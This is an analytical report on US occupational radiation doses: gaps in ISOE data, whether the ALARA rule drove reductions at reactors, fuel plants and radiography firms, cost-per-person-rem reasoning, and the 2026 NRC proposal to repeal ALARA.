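ISOE's annual reports come out years after the period they cover, which leaves serious gaps in the records. NEA's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants (2020)* (2023) appeared in October 2023, and NEA's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants (2021)* (2025) in April 2025. The report on 2022 was still awaiting publication in mid-December 2025. A plant manager who relied on these reports to choose a method would be looking at outages from about three years earlier.

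ISOE publishes reports from individual countries sooner, but the set is not always complete. The July 2025 edition for 2024 included reports from only 12 of the 31 countries, with none from France, Japan or the United States. By December, six reports were still missing, including the American one. Plants are supposed to learn about accidents like the one at Loviisa from ISOE's database of radiation events, but it had received no systematic updates since 2020.

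Some published figures also conflict. For Paks in 2022, ISOE's international table gives 18 person-rem per reactor, while the Hungarian report gives 26 from electronic dosimeters and 30 from the dosimeters used for official monitoring. The lowest figure matches the dose from jobs with a special radiation permit, so it probably omits the dose from other work. For Borssele, the only operating reactor in the Netherlands, the table gives 54 person-rem and the Dutch report 29. The difference equals the dose from that year's outage, which suggests that the table includes the outage dose twice. Errors like these hardly affect the world average, but they matter to anyone comparing individual plants.

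The job data also have a weakness. In December 2025, the board reminded members to report the person-hours for each job, which it considers essential for meaningful comparisons. Without the hours, staff at a plant cannot tell why a job produced less dose elsewhere, so they do not know what to copy.

The largest gap in the data is in North America. In 2025 the Asian centre had collected 98 percent of its data and the European centre 89 percent, but the North American centre had collected only 19 percent. The North American centre was also short of money, which it linked to the planned removal of ALARA from US regulations. The United States had 85 of the network's 351 operating reactors in 2022, more than any other country, so a lasting drop in its reporting would leave every other member with much less data for comparison.

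## Other workplaces under the same rule

ALARA applies to every NRC licensee, so if the rule itself drove doses down at reactors, doses should also have fallen at other workplaces, and at some they did. The table gives the average measurable dose for the four groups of licensees with the most exposed workers.

| Period | Reactors | Fuel plants | Makers and distributors of radioactive products | Industrial radiography |
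|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–99 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 2000–04 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 2005–09 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 2010–14 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 2015–19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 2020–24 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

*Average measurable dose in rem, calculated from successive NRC reports as five years' collective dose divided by five years' count of exposed workers*

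Between the first and last periods, the average fell by 52 percent at reactors, 70 percent at fuel plants and 64 percent at makers and distributors, but by only 13 percent in radiography. The reactor column counts transient workers once for each plant where they worked. With each worker counted only once, the reactor average fell by about 55 percent, from 0.31 rem in 1995 to 0.14 rem in 2024.

All four groups work under ALARA, so none can serve as a control. The comparison can only test whether ALARA alone is enough to lower doses, and the radiography record suggests it is not.

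### Radiography doses have barely fallen

Industrial radiographers look for hidden flaws in pipelines, boilers and ships by sending gamma rays through the metal, usually from a portable source of iridium-192 or cobalt-60. Their average measurable dose was 0.50 rem in 2024, more than three times that of reactor workers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Over the previous five years it was 0.48 rem.

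Radiographers' average dose was 0.54 rem in 1995, peaked at 0.73 rem in 2011 and fell to 0.40 rem in 2021. It was slightly higher in 2015–19 than in 1995–99, so the whole decline in the table comes from the last five years. Much of that decline was probably temporary. Collective dose halved between 2019 and 2021, most likely because there was less work during the COVID-19 pandemic, and by 2023–24 the average dose was back at 0.53 rem.

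Starting the series in 1994 instead of 1995 would make the decline look larger. In its report on 1995, the NRC gave an average of 0.60 rem for 1994, with 2,351 exposed workers. The NRC later lowered the number of workers to 2,007 but left the collective dose unchanged, which raised the average to 0.71 rem. Using that revised figure, the average fell by 30 percent between 1994 and 2024, compared with 7 percent between 1995 and 2024.

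The number of radiography firms reporting to the NRC also fell, from 246 in 1992 to 51 in 2024. States can take over the licensing of radiographers from the NRC, and firms licensed by those states do not have to report doses to the NRC. Radiographers' total reported dose is therefore a poor measure of progress. Even the average could fail to show an improvement if the firms that stopped reporting had lower doses than those that continued.

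A shift between types of work does not explain the flat average. The NRC found that in 2002–04, radiographers at permanent, shielded facilities received only 10 to 12 percent of the average dose of those who travel to job sites, so the overall average would rise if fewer of them reported. But the average for travelling radiographers alone was 0.55 rem in 1995 and 0.51 in 2024, almost the same as for the whole group.

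High doses have become less common among radiographers. The share of exposed radiographers who received 2 rem or more was 8 percent in 2001, a year with an unusually high average, and 4 percent in 2024. Serious overexposures have also occurred, including one in 2003 in which a radiographer received 15.7 rem, more than three times the legal limit, according to the NRC.

The NRC's dose tables do not show how many images crews took. If each radiographer now does more work, the dose per job could have fallen even though the average dose stayed steady.

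### Fuel plants and the dose from inhaled uranium

Fuel plants process uranium into reactor fuel. Workers there can inhale uranium dust, so part of their dose comes from inside the body. Across all reporting licensees, the collective internal dose fell from 1,170 person-rem in 1994 to 103 in 2024, and the average for workers with a measurable internal dose fell from 0.205 to 0.047 rem. In 1994, 364 workers received an internal dose of 1 rem or more, but no worker has received one that high since 2012.

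Fuel plants accounted for about three-quarters of the internal dose in 1994 and over 99 percent in 2024. Their internal dose fell 88 percent over that period, from 867 to 103 person-rem. As at reactors, the decline has nearly stopped. The collective internal dose was 112 person-rem in 2018 and has stayed between 99 and 111 since.

Some of the decline may come from a change in calculation. Plants cannot measure internal dose directly, so they estimate how much uranium a worker took in and multiply it by a dose factor. Their reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use either the ICRP's 1979 or 1994 factors. For insoluble uranium, the newer factors give a much lower dose for the same intake. A plant that switched to them could report a sharp drop in dose even if its workers inhaled as much as before.

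One drop in the records fits this pattern. Between 2001 and 2002 the collective internal dose fell by 44 percent, from 884 to 495 person-rem, while the number of workers with an internal dose fell by only 5 percent. Better dust control could have had the same effect, and the annual dose totals are not enough to distinguish it from a change in the dose factor. The amounts of uranium that workers inhaled could settle the question, because they do not depend on the dose factor. Plants have had to report these amounts since 1994.

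The external dose at fuel plants, which does not depend on these factors, fell much less, from about 227 person-rem in 1995 to 195 in 2024. This comparison is rough because the later figure covers more kinds of plant, including uranium enrichment. Even so, it is a reason not to treat the steep fall in internal dose as proof that protection improved equally.

### How the workplaces differ

Several differences could explain why the same rule had such different results. The table's entries on staff and savings for workplaces other than reactors are inferences from firm size and type of work.

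| | Reactors | Fuel plants | Industrial radiography |
|---|---|---|---|
| People monitored in 2024 | About 1,300 per reactor | About 860 per plant | About 60 per firm |
| Worksite | Fixed | Fixed | Usually temporary |
| Staff dedicated to reducing dose | Common | Likely | Unlikely at small firms |
| Comparison with peers | INPO, ISOE and NRC rankings | Harder, with few plants and varied processes | NRC ranking in 1995 |
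| Inspection | NRC inspectors based at the site | NRC inspections at a fixed site | Crews move, and states oversee most firms |
| Does reducing dose save money? | Often, through shorter outages | Sometimes, through less cleanup | Rarely, because precautions take time |

The worksite probably matters a lot. A reactor owner who installs permanent shielding or cleans a pipe benefits at every later outage, but a radiography crew must set up its protection again at each site. The NRC pointed out that a crew on an oil platform or an elevated tank may have little shielding and no room to move away from the source. Some radiographers' doses may therefore already be as low as is reasonable. The flat average would then be consistent with full compliance, although it would still mean that ALARA did not produce a decline.

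Larger radiography firms had lower average doses in 2024. Firms licensed for 6 to 20 temporary job sites monitored about 170 people each, and their average measurable dose was 0.33 rem. Firms with one to five sites monitored about 50 people each and averaged 0.57 rem. Larger firms may have more specialist staff, but they may also do different work, and only five firms were in the larger category.

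Publishing doses does not seem to be enough to lower them either. In its report on 1995, the NRC ranked radiography firms by average dose, yet the group's average was higher in the following decade. At reactors, INPO combined its dose comparisons with goals and peer pressure.

Reactors have nearly all of these advantages at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It does suggest that ALARA works better where employers have the means to reduce doses and reasons besides ALARA to do so.

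### Did ALARA cause the decline at reactors?

The argument that it did has three premises:

1. Doses really fell, by more than changes in counting can explain.
2. Plants lowered them deliberately, and did not merely benefit from events such as the end of a repair program.
3. Plants made this effort because of ALARA and would have done less without it.

The evidence that doses fell is strong. There is also good evidence of deliberate effort, since the average dose per exposed worker fell and plants measured lower radiation from pipes after cleaning them. It is much less certain that ALARA was the reason for this effort.

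Doses at reactors and among radiographers show no clear break at 1994, when the rule changed from "should" to "shall" and the duty became legally binding. Reactor doses had been falling by about 11 percent a year and continued to fall by roughly 10 percent a year until the late 1990s. Radiographers averaged 0.53 rem in 1993 and 0.54 in 1995. The change in the rule is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, because doses should then have fallen faster after 1994. The earlier advisory duty may have had some effect.

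### Rival explanations

Changes in how dose is calculated can distort comparisons between years before and after 1994. The recorded collective dose at fuel plants more than tripled that year, from 339 to 1,147 person-rem, when the total began to include internal dose. At reactors, the share of the collective dose from individual doses above 1.5 rem seemed to drop from 22 to 8 percent, but the NRC calculated that the old method would have given 23 percent instead of 8. Changes in method cannot explain the 74 percent fall in reactors' average collective dose since 1994, because reactors have used the same method, reporting individual doses, throughout that period.

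The end of the retrofits required after the Three Mile Island accident explains only part of the fall in collective dose at reactors. Before 1987, special maintenance, which included the retrofits, accounted for 35 to 45 percent of the collective dose. Even at 45 percent, it produced no more than about 25,000 person-rem in 1984. The fleet's dose fell by about 34,000 person-rem between 1984 and 1995, so at least a quarter of the fall came from other work. The true share is probably larger, because special maintenance did not disappear and much of it had nothing to do with the accident. Retrofits explain little of the decline after 1987, by which time plants had completed most of them.

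The lower dose limit introduced in 1994 seems to explain little of the decline. Until then, the rules allowed some workers up to 12 rem in a year, and the new limit was 5. A lower limit should mainly reduce doses among workers near it, but only 15 workers at all reporting licensees exceeded 5 rem in 1985, nine years before the change. The expectation of tighter rules may have had more influence. The number of workers above 2 rem fell from 4,734 in 1985 to 366 in 2004, and by the mid-1990s reactor owners had their own controls for anyone who exceeded 1 rem.

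Dose limits explain the fall in lower doses less well. The number of reactor workers who received 0.25 to 0.5 rem halved between 1994 and 2012, although these doses were far below any limit. Radiographers worked under the same limit and received doses closer to it, so it should have affected them more, but their average dose hardly changed.

Plants could also have reduced doses by shortening outages for profit. If they had only shortened the work, the dose per hour worked would have stayed the same. The NRC does not publish fleet-wide hours in radiation areas, so only indirect evidence is available. Reactors' output as a share of capacity hardly changed between 2001 and 2016, while their average collective dose fell by half, so more running time cannot explain most of that decline.

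The profit motive is hard to rule out as an explanation for lower doses, because shorter outages, cleaner pipes and fewer repairs all save money. Measures that cost the owner money would be better evidence of ALARA's effect, but the most effective of these, decontaminating a whole reactor coolant system, was rare.

The closure of old plants could explain part of the decline in average dose. The best test would follow only the reactors that operated throughout the period, but a rough calculation can set an upper limit on the effect. In 1995 the ten sites with the highest doses per reactor, with 13 reactors in total, accounted for 34 percent of the BWR dose and 24 percent of the PWR dose. Removing all of them lowers that year's average from 198 person-rem per reactor to about 160. The 2024 average was 53, so most of the decline must have happened at other plants.

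Closures can also explain less of a short-term change in dose than reported. The fleet's dose fell by 749 person-rem in 2019, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission named the closures of Three Mile Island's unit 1 and of Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, as the main reason. But one average PWR and one average BWR would account for only about 145 person-rem of that drop. The remaining reactors also had lower average doses, and total outage time fell by 12 percent.

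Retrofits, closures and changes in counting therefore leave much of the decline unexplained. ALARA probably contributed to the rest by giving plants a reason to appoint specialists, review jobs and compare results. But commercial incentives and pressure from INPO encouraged the same efforts, and the dose records cannot show how much each contributed.

### Attempts to measure the effect

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's evaluation plan for fiscal year 2022 included an assessment of how effective its radiation protection program was with respect to ALARA. The agency concluded from trends in the dose data that the program was effective for every category of licensee. The radiography data do not support this well, since the average dose was 0.53 rem in both 1997 and 2019. Doses did fall at reactors and fuel plants, but a trend alone cannot separate the effect of ALARA from that of the other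 causes.

An earlier NRC projection came closer to estimating what would have happened without further improvement, although the NRC did not design it to test ALARA. The agency fitted a statistical model to doses at reactor sites from 1973 to 1995, using each site's age, size, reactor type, electricity output and recent doses. The model allowed for a typical pattern in which doses rise during a plant's early years and then decline as work becomes routine. It projected a collective dose of 19,056 person-rem for 2000. The actual dose was 12,652 person-rem, about a third lower.

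Plant closures explain some of the gap, because the number of reactors fell from 109 to 104 and the model had allowed for only one closure. Even if workers at each of the five had received a collective dose of 653 person-rem a year, the highest figure for any PWR in 1995, the closures would explain only about half of the gap. The rest arose because doses fell faster than the model predicted from the plants' ages and past records. The model had no variable for ALARA effort, so the gap could equally reflect shorter outages or pressure from other plants.

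Radiography may offer a better test, because states now license most of the firms and can enforce the rule differently. A study could compare doses at similar firms before and after a state changed its inspections, ideally with data on how many images each crew took. The NRC has published doses from state-licensed facilities for 1997 to 2010, which could be a starting point.

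## Why the decline levelled off

US doses stopped falling between 2016 and 2019, and there are four main explanations. Operators may have already made every reduction worth its cost. Doses may be near a physical minimum, since people still have to enter radiation areas to refuel, inspect and repair a reactor. Ageing equipment may require enough extra work to offset the dose saved by better methods. Or operators may be trying less hard, because of budget cuts, retirements or satisfaction with already low doses. Several of these could be true at once, but only reduced effort would suggest that operators are falling short of ALARA.

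### The money value of an avoided person-rem

A plant can judge whether a protective measure is reasonable by comparing its cost with the value of the dose it avoids. In its own cost-benefit analyses, the NRC values a person-rem by multiplying the risk of fatal cancer per person-rem by the value of a statistical life. The value of a statistical life is what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $126 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $12.6 million to prevent one expected death.

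The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* page gives the figure in force as $7,300 per person-rem in 2025 dollars, with a range of $4,300 to $10,700 for testing how much the result depends on it. The value has changed several times:

| Adopted | Dollars per person-rem | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1,000 | Interim figure |
| 1995 | 2,000 | $3 million × 0.00073, rounded |
| 2022 | 5,200 (2014 dollars) | $9.0 million × 0.00058 |
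| Latest update | 7,300 (2025 dollars) | $12.6 million × 0.00058 |

Regulators first needed a dollar value for each person-rem of dose avoided when they wrote a rule on radioactive releases from reactors. Published estimates ranged from $10 to $980, and the NRC found no consensus among them, so it chose $1,000 as an interim measure. Half a century later, that figure still applies to the design of systems that treat releases.

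Much of the increase since 1975 is inflation, because $1,000 then had about the same buying power as $6,000 in 2025. The 1995 value was not indexed, and by 2014 inflation had reduced its buying power by more than a third. When the NRC (2022) announced the $5,200 value, it also adopted a method for keeping it up to date.

The 1995 risk factor also included non-fatal cancers and hereditary effects, while the present one covers only cancer deaths.

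### Power companies often use higher values

Reactor owners can choose the monetary value they place on avoided dose in ALARA decisions, and the NRC has noted that they use higher values because of labour costs. A worker who reaches the company's own dose limit can't do more radiation work that year, so the owner has to find a replacement.

*The values and the uses of the reference monetary value* (2020) reports a 2017 international survey of 220 reactors, 176 of which used a monetary value for radiation dose. Companies with a single value reported figures from about $5,000 to $56,000 per person-rem at the exchange rates of the time, with a median of about $13,500. The NRC's official figure was still $2,000.

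Exelon, which then owned the largest US reactor fleet, linked the dollar value it placed on avoiding a person-rem of dose to each plant's radiation protection ranking by INPO. Plants in the top quarter of the ranking used about $20,000 per person-rem, and plants in the bottom quarter used about $80,000. The higher value justified more spending on dose reduction at the plants with the most room to improve.

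Other companies place a higher value on avoiding a person-rem when the individual worker's dose is higher. At Leibstadt in Switzerland, a person-rem was worth ten times as much for workers at 2 rem a year as for those below 1 rem. Under such a system, falling doses make further reductions harder to justify because each measure saves less dose and each person-rem saved is worth less. The labour savings also shrink because fewer workers come near their company's dose limit.

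In practice, the calculation is only one part of the decision. Companies in the survey used it no more than ten times a year, mainly for large projects, and often went ahead with projects that cost more than the value allowed. Eight American plants had stopped using a value on their lawyers' advice. Companies without a value said they still applied ALARA.

### How an unchanged test produces a plateau

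Suppose a $6,000 shield would save 2.0 person-rem on a job, but the workers who install it would receive 0.5 person-rem. The net saving is 1.5 person-rem, worth $10,950 at the NRC's current value, so the plant should buy the shield.

If the plant cleans its pipes first, the dose rate halves. The shield would then save 1.0 person-rem, but workers would receive 0.25 person-rem installing it. The net saving of 0.75 person-rem is worth $5,475, less than the price of the shield, so the plant should not buy it. The result is the same at the 2022 value of $5,200 per person-rem, which makes the net saving worth $7,800 without the cleaning and $3,900 with it.

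A higher value postpones this point but does not remove it:

| Dose rate compared with the start | Net saving (person-rem) | Worth at $7,300 | Worth at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.5 | $10,950 | $30,000 |
| Half | 0.75 | $5,475 | $15,000 |
| A quarter | 0.375 | $2,738 | $7,500 |
| An eighth | 0.188 | $1,369 | $3,750 |

In general, the shield is worth buying if

r × (S − I) × V > C

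where r is the dose rate as a fraction of its starting level, S is the dose the shield would originally have saved, I is the original installation dose, V is the value of a person-rem and C is the cost. At $7,300, the shield fails the test once the dose rate has fallen by about 45 percent.

A plant that applies this test to every possible measure will carry out the cheap ones and reject the rest. Its doses will then level off, even though it complies fully with ALARA and keeps looking for improvements.

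The cut-off is imprecise. At the top of the NRC's range, $10,700 per person-rem, the shield would still be worth buying after the dose rate had halved. The cut-off also shifts over time because the NRC's value rises with both prices and real incomes, though growth in real incomes added only about 0.5 percent a year between 2014 and 2025. New technology can shift it much more by making dose reductions cheaper.

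### Have plants run out of reasonable measures?

The cost test fits both the gradual slowing of the decline before the plateau and the rarity of whole-system decontamination, which works well but is expensive.

Differences between similar plants suggest, however, that not all of them have reached the limit of what is reasonable. In 2022–24, the collective dose per reactor at Quad Cities was still almost twice that at its sister plant, Dresden. A plant whose pipes are more radioactive gains more from each shield or cleaning, so more measures are reasonable there, and these should bring its doses closer to those of similar plants. If all American BWRs had matched Dresden's average, the average for US reactors of both types would have been about 45 person-rem instead of 56.

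That is a rough estimate of the room for improvement, because not all BWRs share Dresden's design and some may have deposits or materials that are expensive to remove. But given the gap, at least some plants probably still have reasonable options left.

Some measures still easily justify their cost, such as the 3D-printed tungsten shields at Wolf Creek. A shield costs $10,500 and saves about 2 person-rem per outage, which works out to $5,250 per person-rem if the plant uses it only once. Over ten outages, the cost falls to about $525 per person-rem, not counting cleaning between uses. For an average PWR that refuels every 18 months, 2 person-rem is about 4 percent of the dose over a full cycle, roughly equal to one year of the earlier decline.

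Wolf Creek's staff had to find a suitable printer and material and test a prototype before they could use the printed shields, so the plant may not have overlooked a long-standing opportunity. Doses could therefore still have levelled off because of the cost of older methods. But if other plants could use the shields just as cheaply and do not, cost will not explain their flat doses well.

### Is there a physical minimum?

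Present reactors require some refuelling and inspection work, and therefore some dose, however highly the company values avoiding it. But the average plant's dose is well above that minimum. Harris refuelled and passed its inspections in 2022–24 with about 60 percent less dose than the average American PWR, though other plants may be unable to match that at a reasonable cost.

Plants can also lower the minimum dose from work they can't avoid. A required inspection may always take a certain number of hours, but the dose depends on how radioactive the area is and whether a person has to be there. At the December 2025 meeting of ISOE, the American representative reported that plants were using robots, ultrasonic decontamination and more efficient fuel cleaning. A presentation on Cook, a PWR plant in Michigan, described special resins that removed cobalt very effectively without zinc injection.

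A physical minimum may well limit further dose reductions in certain jobs at the best plants. It is a poor explanation for the levelling off of the national average, because most plants still have higher doses than the best ones.

### Ageing plants and extra work

Radiation protection managers often mention ageing plants. The NEA lists them, along with life extension and economic pressure, among the challenges to keeping doses low. At the ISOE meeting, the Swedish representative also described ageing plants as a challenge, and the British representative attributed recent dose increases at Sizewell B, the UK's only PWR, to defects and a wider scope of work.

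American owners are renewing licences to run reactors for up to 80 years, and some are also raising their reactors' power. Higher power can increase dose rates, especially at boiling water reactors. These changes could increase doses in future, but there is less evidence that extra work caused American doses to level off.

Before the plateau, doses were falling by about 4 percent a year. If better methods had kept cutting the dose from a given amount of work at that rate, the work per reactor would have had to grow by roughly 18 percent between 2017–20 and 2021–24 to keep doses level. But the number of exposed workers per reactor fell by 11 percent, so each would have had to spend about a third more time in radiation areas, unless ageing also made those areas more radioactive.

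That is a large change, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not publish the fleet-wide hours that could confirm it. Outage time is a poor substitute because total outage hours rose slightly in 2024, while the NRC recorded a 12 percent fall in the fleet's collective dose.

Plant ageing probably offset some of the dose reductions in the United States, but it is unlikely to fully explain why the decline levelled off. It is a stronger explanation in France and Canada, where life-extension projects account for large, identifiable doses.

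### Has effort weakened?

A shortage of experienced radiation protection staff may have contributed to the levelling off. At the ISOE meeting, Sweden reported a shortage of young radiation protection specialists, Britain described national efforts to fill similar gaps, and Japan reported difficulty keeping experienced staff after long shutdowns. In the United States, the number of reactor workers receiving at least 1 rem a year has risen, even though the workforce shrank. Weaker control of high-dose jobs could explain this rise, but so could more difficult repairs.

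Low doses also reduce the pressure from regulators. The average BWR could more than double its dose before the NRC would consider rating an overrun as more significant for safety. INPO's rankings should work against complacency, because some plants will always be in the bottom quarter however low doses become.

The hardest explanation to test is that American plants now put less effort into reducing doses, because nobody publishes figures on how much they spend on this work or how many people they employ to do it. This possibility is also a serious objection to reading the plateau as a sign of full compliance, since doses can stay flat whether a plant has looked for cheaper ways to reduce them and found none or has stopped looking.

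Comparing similar plants and tracking how new methods spread can help tell these cases apart. If effort is strong everywhere, sister plants should have similar doses, and a cheap method that works at one should soon appear at others. The difference in dose between Dresden and Quad Cities suggests that some plants could do more, but it does not show that either plant is trying less than before. Quad Cities has reduced its doses substantially over two decades and may have had a worse starting point.

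The second check is more encouraging but incomplete. American plants are still developing new methods, and other plants have shown interest in Wolf Creek's shields. But presentations at ISOE meetings are usually about successes, so they contain little information about plants that have done nothing new. ISOE does not track adoption closely enough to show how many such plants there are.

Plants could provide better evidence by publishing the measures they rejected, with the cost and expected dose saving of each. If even the cheapest rejected measure cost more per person-rem avoided than the monetary value the plant places on avoiding a person-rem, the plant would have a good case that its doses were as low as reasonable. Many rejected measures costing less than that value would suggest that the plant had reduced its efforts or was short of money or staff, and an empty list might mean that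 it had not looked for further measures.

The available evidence best supports a combination of causes. The rising cost of avoiding each person-rem probably slowed the decline at most plants, and extra work offset some of the gains. Differences between similar plants suggest that weaker effort may also have contributed at some of them, but the data can't show how much.

### Optimising and minimising

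Some radiation protection specialists complain that plants and regulators reduce doses too far. They argue that ALARA, which requires optimising protection, has in practice become a demand to minimise dose whatever the cost.

Optimising protection means choosing the option with the lowest sum of its cost and the money value of the remaining dose. Suppose a job would give workers 8 person-rem without any protection. Shielding costs $10,000 and reduces the dose to 4 person-rem, while decontamination costs $60,000 and reduces it to 1. At $7,300 per person-rem, the total is $58,400 with no protection, $39,200 with shielding and $67,300 with decontamination. Shielding is therefore the best choice, but a plant that wanted to minimise dose would choose decontamination.

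The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Optimisation* (2021) summarises a workshop in Lisbon at which 86 experts discussed this problem. They agreed that minimising dose had sometimes replaced optimising, partly because the effects of low doses are uncertain and partly because there was no guidance on how safe is safe enough. They also warned that reducing one risk as far as possible can leave others too high. This concern applies to Fukushima Daiichi, whose owner told ISOE in 2025 that heat stress, not radiation, was the main risk to cleanup workers there in summer.

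Chambers (2021), a consultant, complained that people often take ALARA to mean driving individual doses as low as possible and "be damned the expense". In Britain, where the equivalent duty is to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a report covered by Nuclear Engineering International attributed disproportionate costs partly to unclear guidance about tolerable risk. It proposed that regulators normally treat risks at or below a "broadly acceptable" level as already low enough. Under this approach, a plateau below that level would be the intended result.

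The American dose records do not fit well with the claim that plants minimised doses at any cost. If plants had ignored expense, more would have decontaminated whole reactor systems, and doses at sister plants would probably be more similar. The complaint has more support in other areas, and the Lisbon report gives waste management, site cleanup and releases during operation as examples. *Synthesis of reflections and conclusions of the SFRP-IRPA workshop on the reasonableness* (Schneider, Lecomte and colleagues, 2017) also identified radioactive releases as an area where companies tended to minimise.

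Even so, some plants may spend more on protecting workers than the health benefit alone would justify. Exelon's highest value per person-rem was about 11 times the NRC's current one. The extra spending is not necessarily wasted, because part of the difference reflects labour savings and the company's interest in its rankings. But doses can stay flat even when spending per person-rem is high.

Participants in a workshop that Schneider and colleagues summarised credited ALARA with much of the past reduction in doses to nuclear plant workers, but asked how much room for improvement remained in normal operation and which criteria should decide whether an investment was reasonable. They noted that operators and regulators may answer differently. The ICRP set up a task group on what "reasonable" means, which was still drafting its report in October 2025 (ICRP, 2025).

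## The 2026 US proposal to remove ALARA

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims in part to expand US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Section 5(b) required the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold (LNT) model behind it, and to consider "determinate" limits, under which a plant would only have to show that doses were below a fixed value.

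The Department of Energy, which oversees national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites, acted first and had stopped using ALARA by July 2026, according to McDermott. The NRC published its own proposal on July 15 and took comments until August 31. The order called for a final rule in November 2026, but the NRC plans to issue it in February 2027. The rule would take effect 30 days after publication, and NRC licensees must follow ALARA until then.

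### What the NRC would keep and what it would replace

The annual limit for workers would stay at 5 rem, and the NRC would still assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. The agency considered determinate limits for cancer, as the order required, but rejected them because scientists have not agreed on a safe threshold. It cited a 2020 review that concluded that a threshold, if one existed, would be no higher than 1 rem. Kriha and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, expect that keeping this linear model will make the rule easier to defend in court, since the NRC reached the same conclusion in 2021.

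The main change is that licensees would no longer have to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable. The revised section 20.1101(b) would instead require them to use procedures, engineering controls and "a graded approach to dose management" to keep doses within the limits. Today, if the average dose at a plant doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 rem, an inspector could ask whether the plant had made a reasonable effort to prevent it. Under the revised section, the inspector would have little reason to ask, because both doses are far below the 5 rem limit. Licensees would also have to review their programs "periodically" instead of at least once a year.

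The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes its proposal as a return to ALARA's original intent. It interprets that intent as requiring reductions below the limit only if they are reasonable and help a licensee comply with the limit. This interpretation is narrower than the ICRP's principle of optimisation, under which avoiding dose has value even when nobody is near a limit.

### The steps and their dose triggers

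A graded approach, as the NRC defines it, adds protective measures as a worker's expected or actual dose passes fixed thresholds. The NRC gives these examples for workers:

| Expected dose in a year | What the employer must do | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Survey radiation levels, control access, post signs and labels | No |
| Above 0.1 rem | Train the worker in radiation safety | No |
| Above 0.5 rem | Monitor the worker's individual dose | No |
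| Above 5 rem | Authorise the extra dose in advance under a special procedure | Partly |

Existing law already requires every step in the table below the 5 rem limit. The table has no trigger between 0.5 rem and the limit, a range that covers nine-tenths of the permitted dose. The NRC plans to fill this gap with guidance on measures such as shielding and extra work planning. In 2024, about 2,100 of the 35,720 reactor workers with a measurable dose received 0.5 rem or more. For the other 94 percent, the graded approach would add nothing to existing requirements.

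The guidance would also let a licensee reject a measure that costs more per person-rem avoided than the NRC's value, which the proposal sets at the 2022 figure of $5,200. This comparison is one acceptable method, and licensees could propose others.

The last row of the table lists a new procedure, the planned occupational dose limit extension, which would let a worker use dose allowance left over from earlier years, up to 10 rem in one year and 25 rem over the current year and the previous four. For example, a worker who received 1 rem in each of the past four years would have 21 rem of the five-year allowance left and could receive the full 10 rem this year. The total for the previous four years would then be 13 rem, so the worker could receive another 10 rem next year. The ICRP recommends no more than 10 rem over five years. The employer would have to approve the extension in writing and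 explain the risks to the worker, and could not use it for minors or for women who have declared a pregnancy.

A similar procedure, the planned special exposure, already allows up to 10 rem in a year. It requires the worker's lifetime dose history and limits the extra dose to 25 rem over a lifetime. No licensee has reported using it since its introduction in 1991. Reactor owners may have little use for the extension either, since none of their workers has reached 3 rem in a year since 2018.

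### The case for repeal

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chairman Ho Nieh has compared ALARA to a speed limit with an added instruction to drive slower. Drivers under such a rule could never be sure they were going slowly enough. In the NRC's *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), Nieh said the agency was removing "unnecessary ambiguity" and was not lowering the safety standard.

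Nieh's comparison supports repeal less than it seems to, because most US states do require drivers to go slower than the posted limit when conditions make that reasonable, and courts have applied this standard for decades. The comparison does illustrate how hard it is to plan around a duty with no numerical threshold, especially for a company designing a reactor that nobody has built before.

The NRC's fuller argument is that fear of enforcement has changed how ALARA is applied. ALARA requires only reasonable dose reductions, but the agency says plants have come to be expected to use any available method, however little dose it saves. The agency considered clarifying the rule but concluded that this would not solve the problem for long.

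As evidence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that licensees differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and that most use values well above the agency's own. This supports the complaint about inconsistency better than the complaint about excess, because companies have business reasons to use high values, such as labour costs. The agency also does not seem to have enforced ALARA very strictly at reactors. For example, Fermi 2 received no violation in 2014 for a job that produced four times its planned dose.

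The argument that little is left to gain is stronger. By the NRC's risk factor, the 4,903 person-rem that reactor workers received in 2024 would eventually cause about three cancer deaths. Roughly 7,000 of those 35,720 workers would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the difference. At $7,300 per person-rem, eliminating all of that dose would be worth about $36 million a year, or $385,000 per reactor, which is less than a large reactor loses in sales during half a day of outage.

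The direct savings from repeal also look small. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry $9.5 million a year and regulators about $1 million. The rules for industrial radiography account for 33,264 of the roughly 37,300 hours of paperwork the proposal would eliminate each year. The agency did not quantify other benefits, such as faster design of new reactors, and these would have to be large for repeal to contribute much to a fourfold expansion of nuclear power.

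### The case against repeal

Opponents include the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer who led the Department of Energy's nuclear office under President Biden. They argue that under the model the NRC has decided to keep, in which risk rises in proportion to dose, doses below the limit still do harm. They add that the limit is far above what workers now receive. It is about 36 times the average dose of exposed reactor workers in 2024.

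The next table shows how far doses could rise without exceeding the limit. The last two rows show how little protection the limit alone would guarantee. They are not forecasts, since no plant has any reason to expose everyone to such doses.

| Situation | Collective dose (person-rem) | Expected cancer deaths from one year's work |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor workers in 2024 | 4,903 | 3 |
| The same 93 reactors at the 1994 average | 18,900 | 11 |
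| All 35,720 exposed workers at 2 rem | 71,400 | 41 |
| All 35,720 exposed workers at the 5 rem limit | 178,600 | 104 |

*Calculated with the NRC's current factor of 0.00058 deaths per person-rem*

A worker who received the limit every year for 40 years would accumulate 200 rem. At the same risk per rem, that would add about 12 percentage points to the worker's risk of dying from cancer. Forty years at the 2024 average dose would add about 0.3 points.

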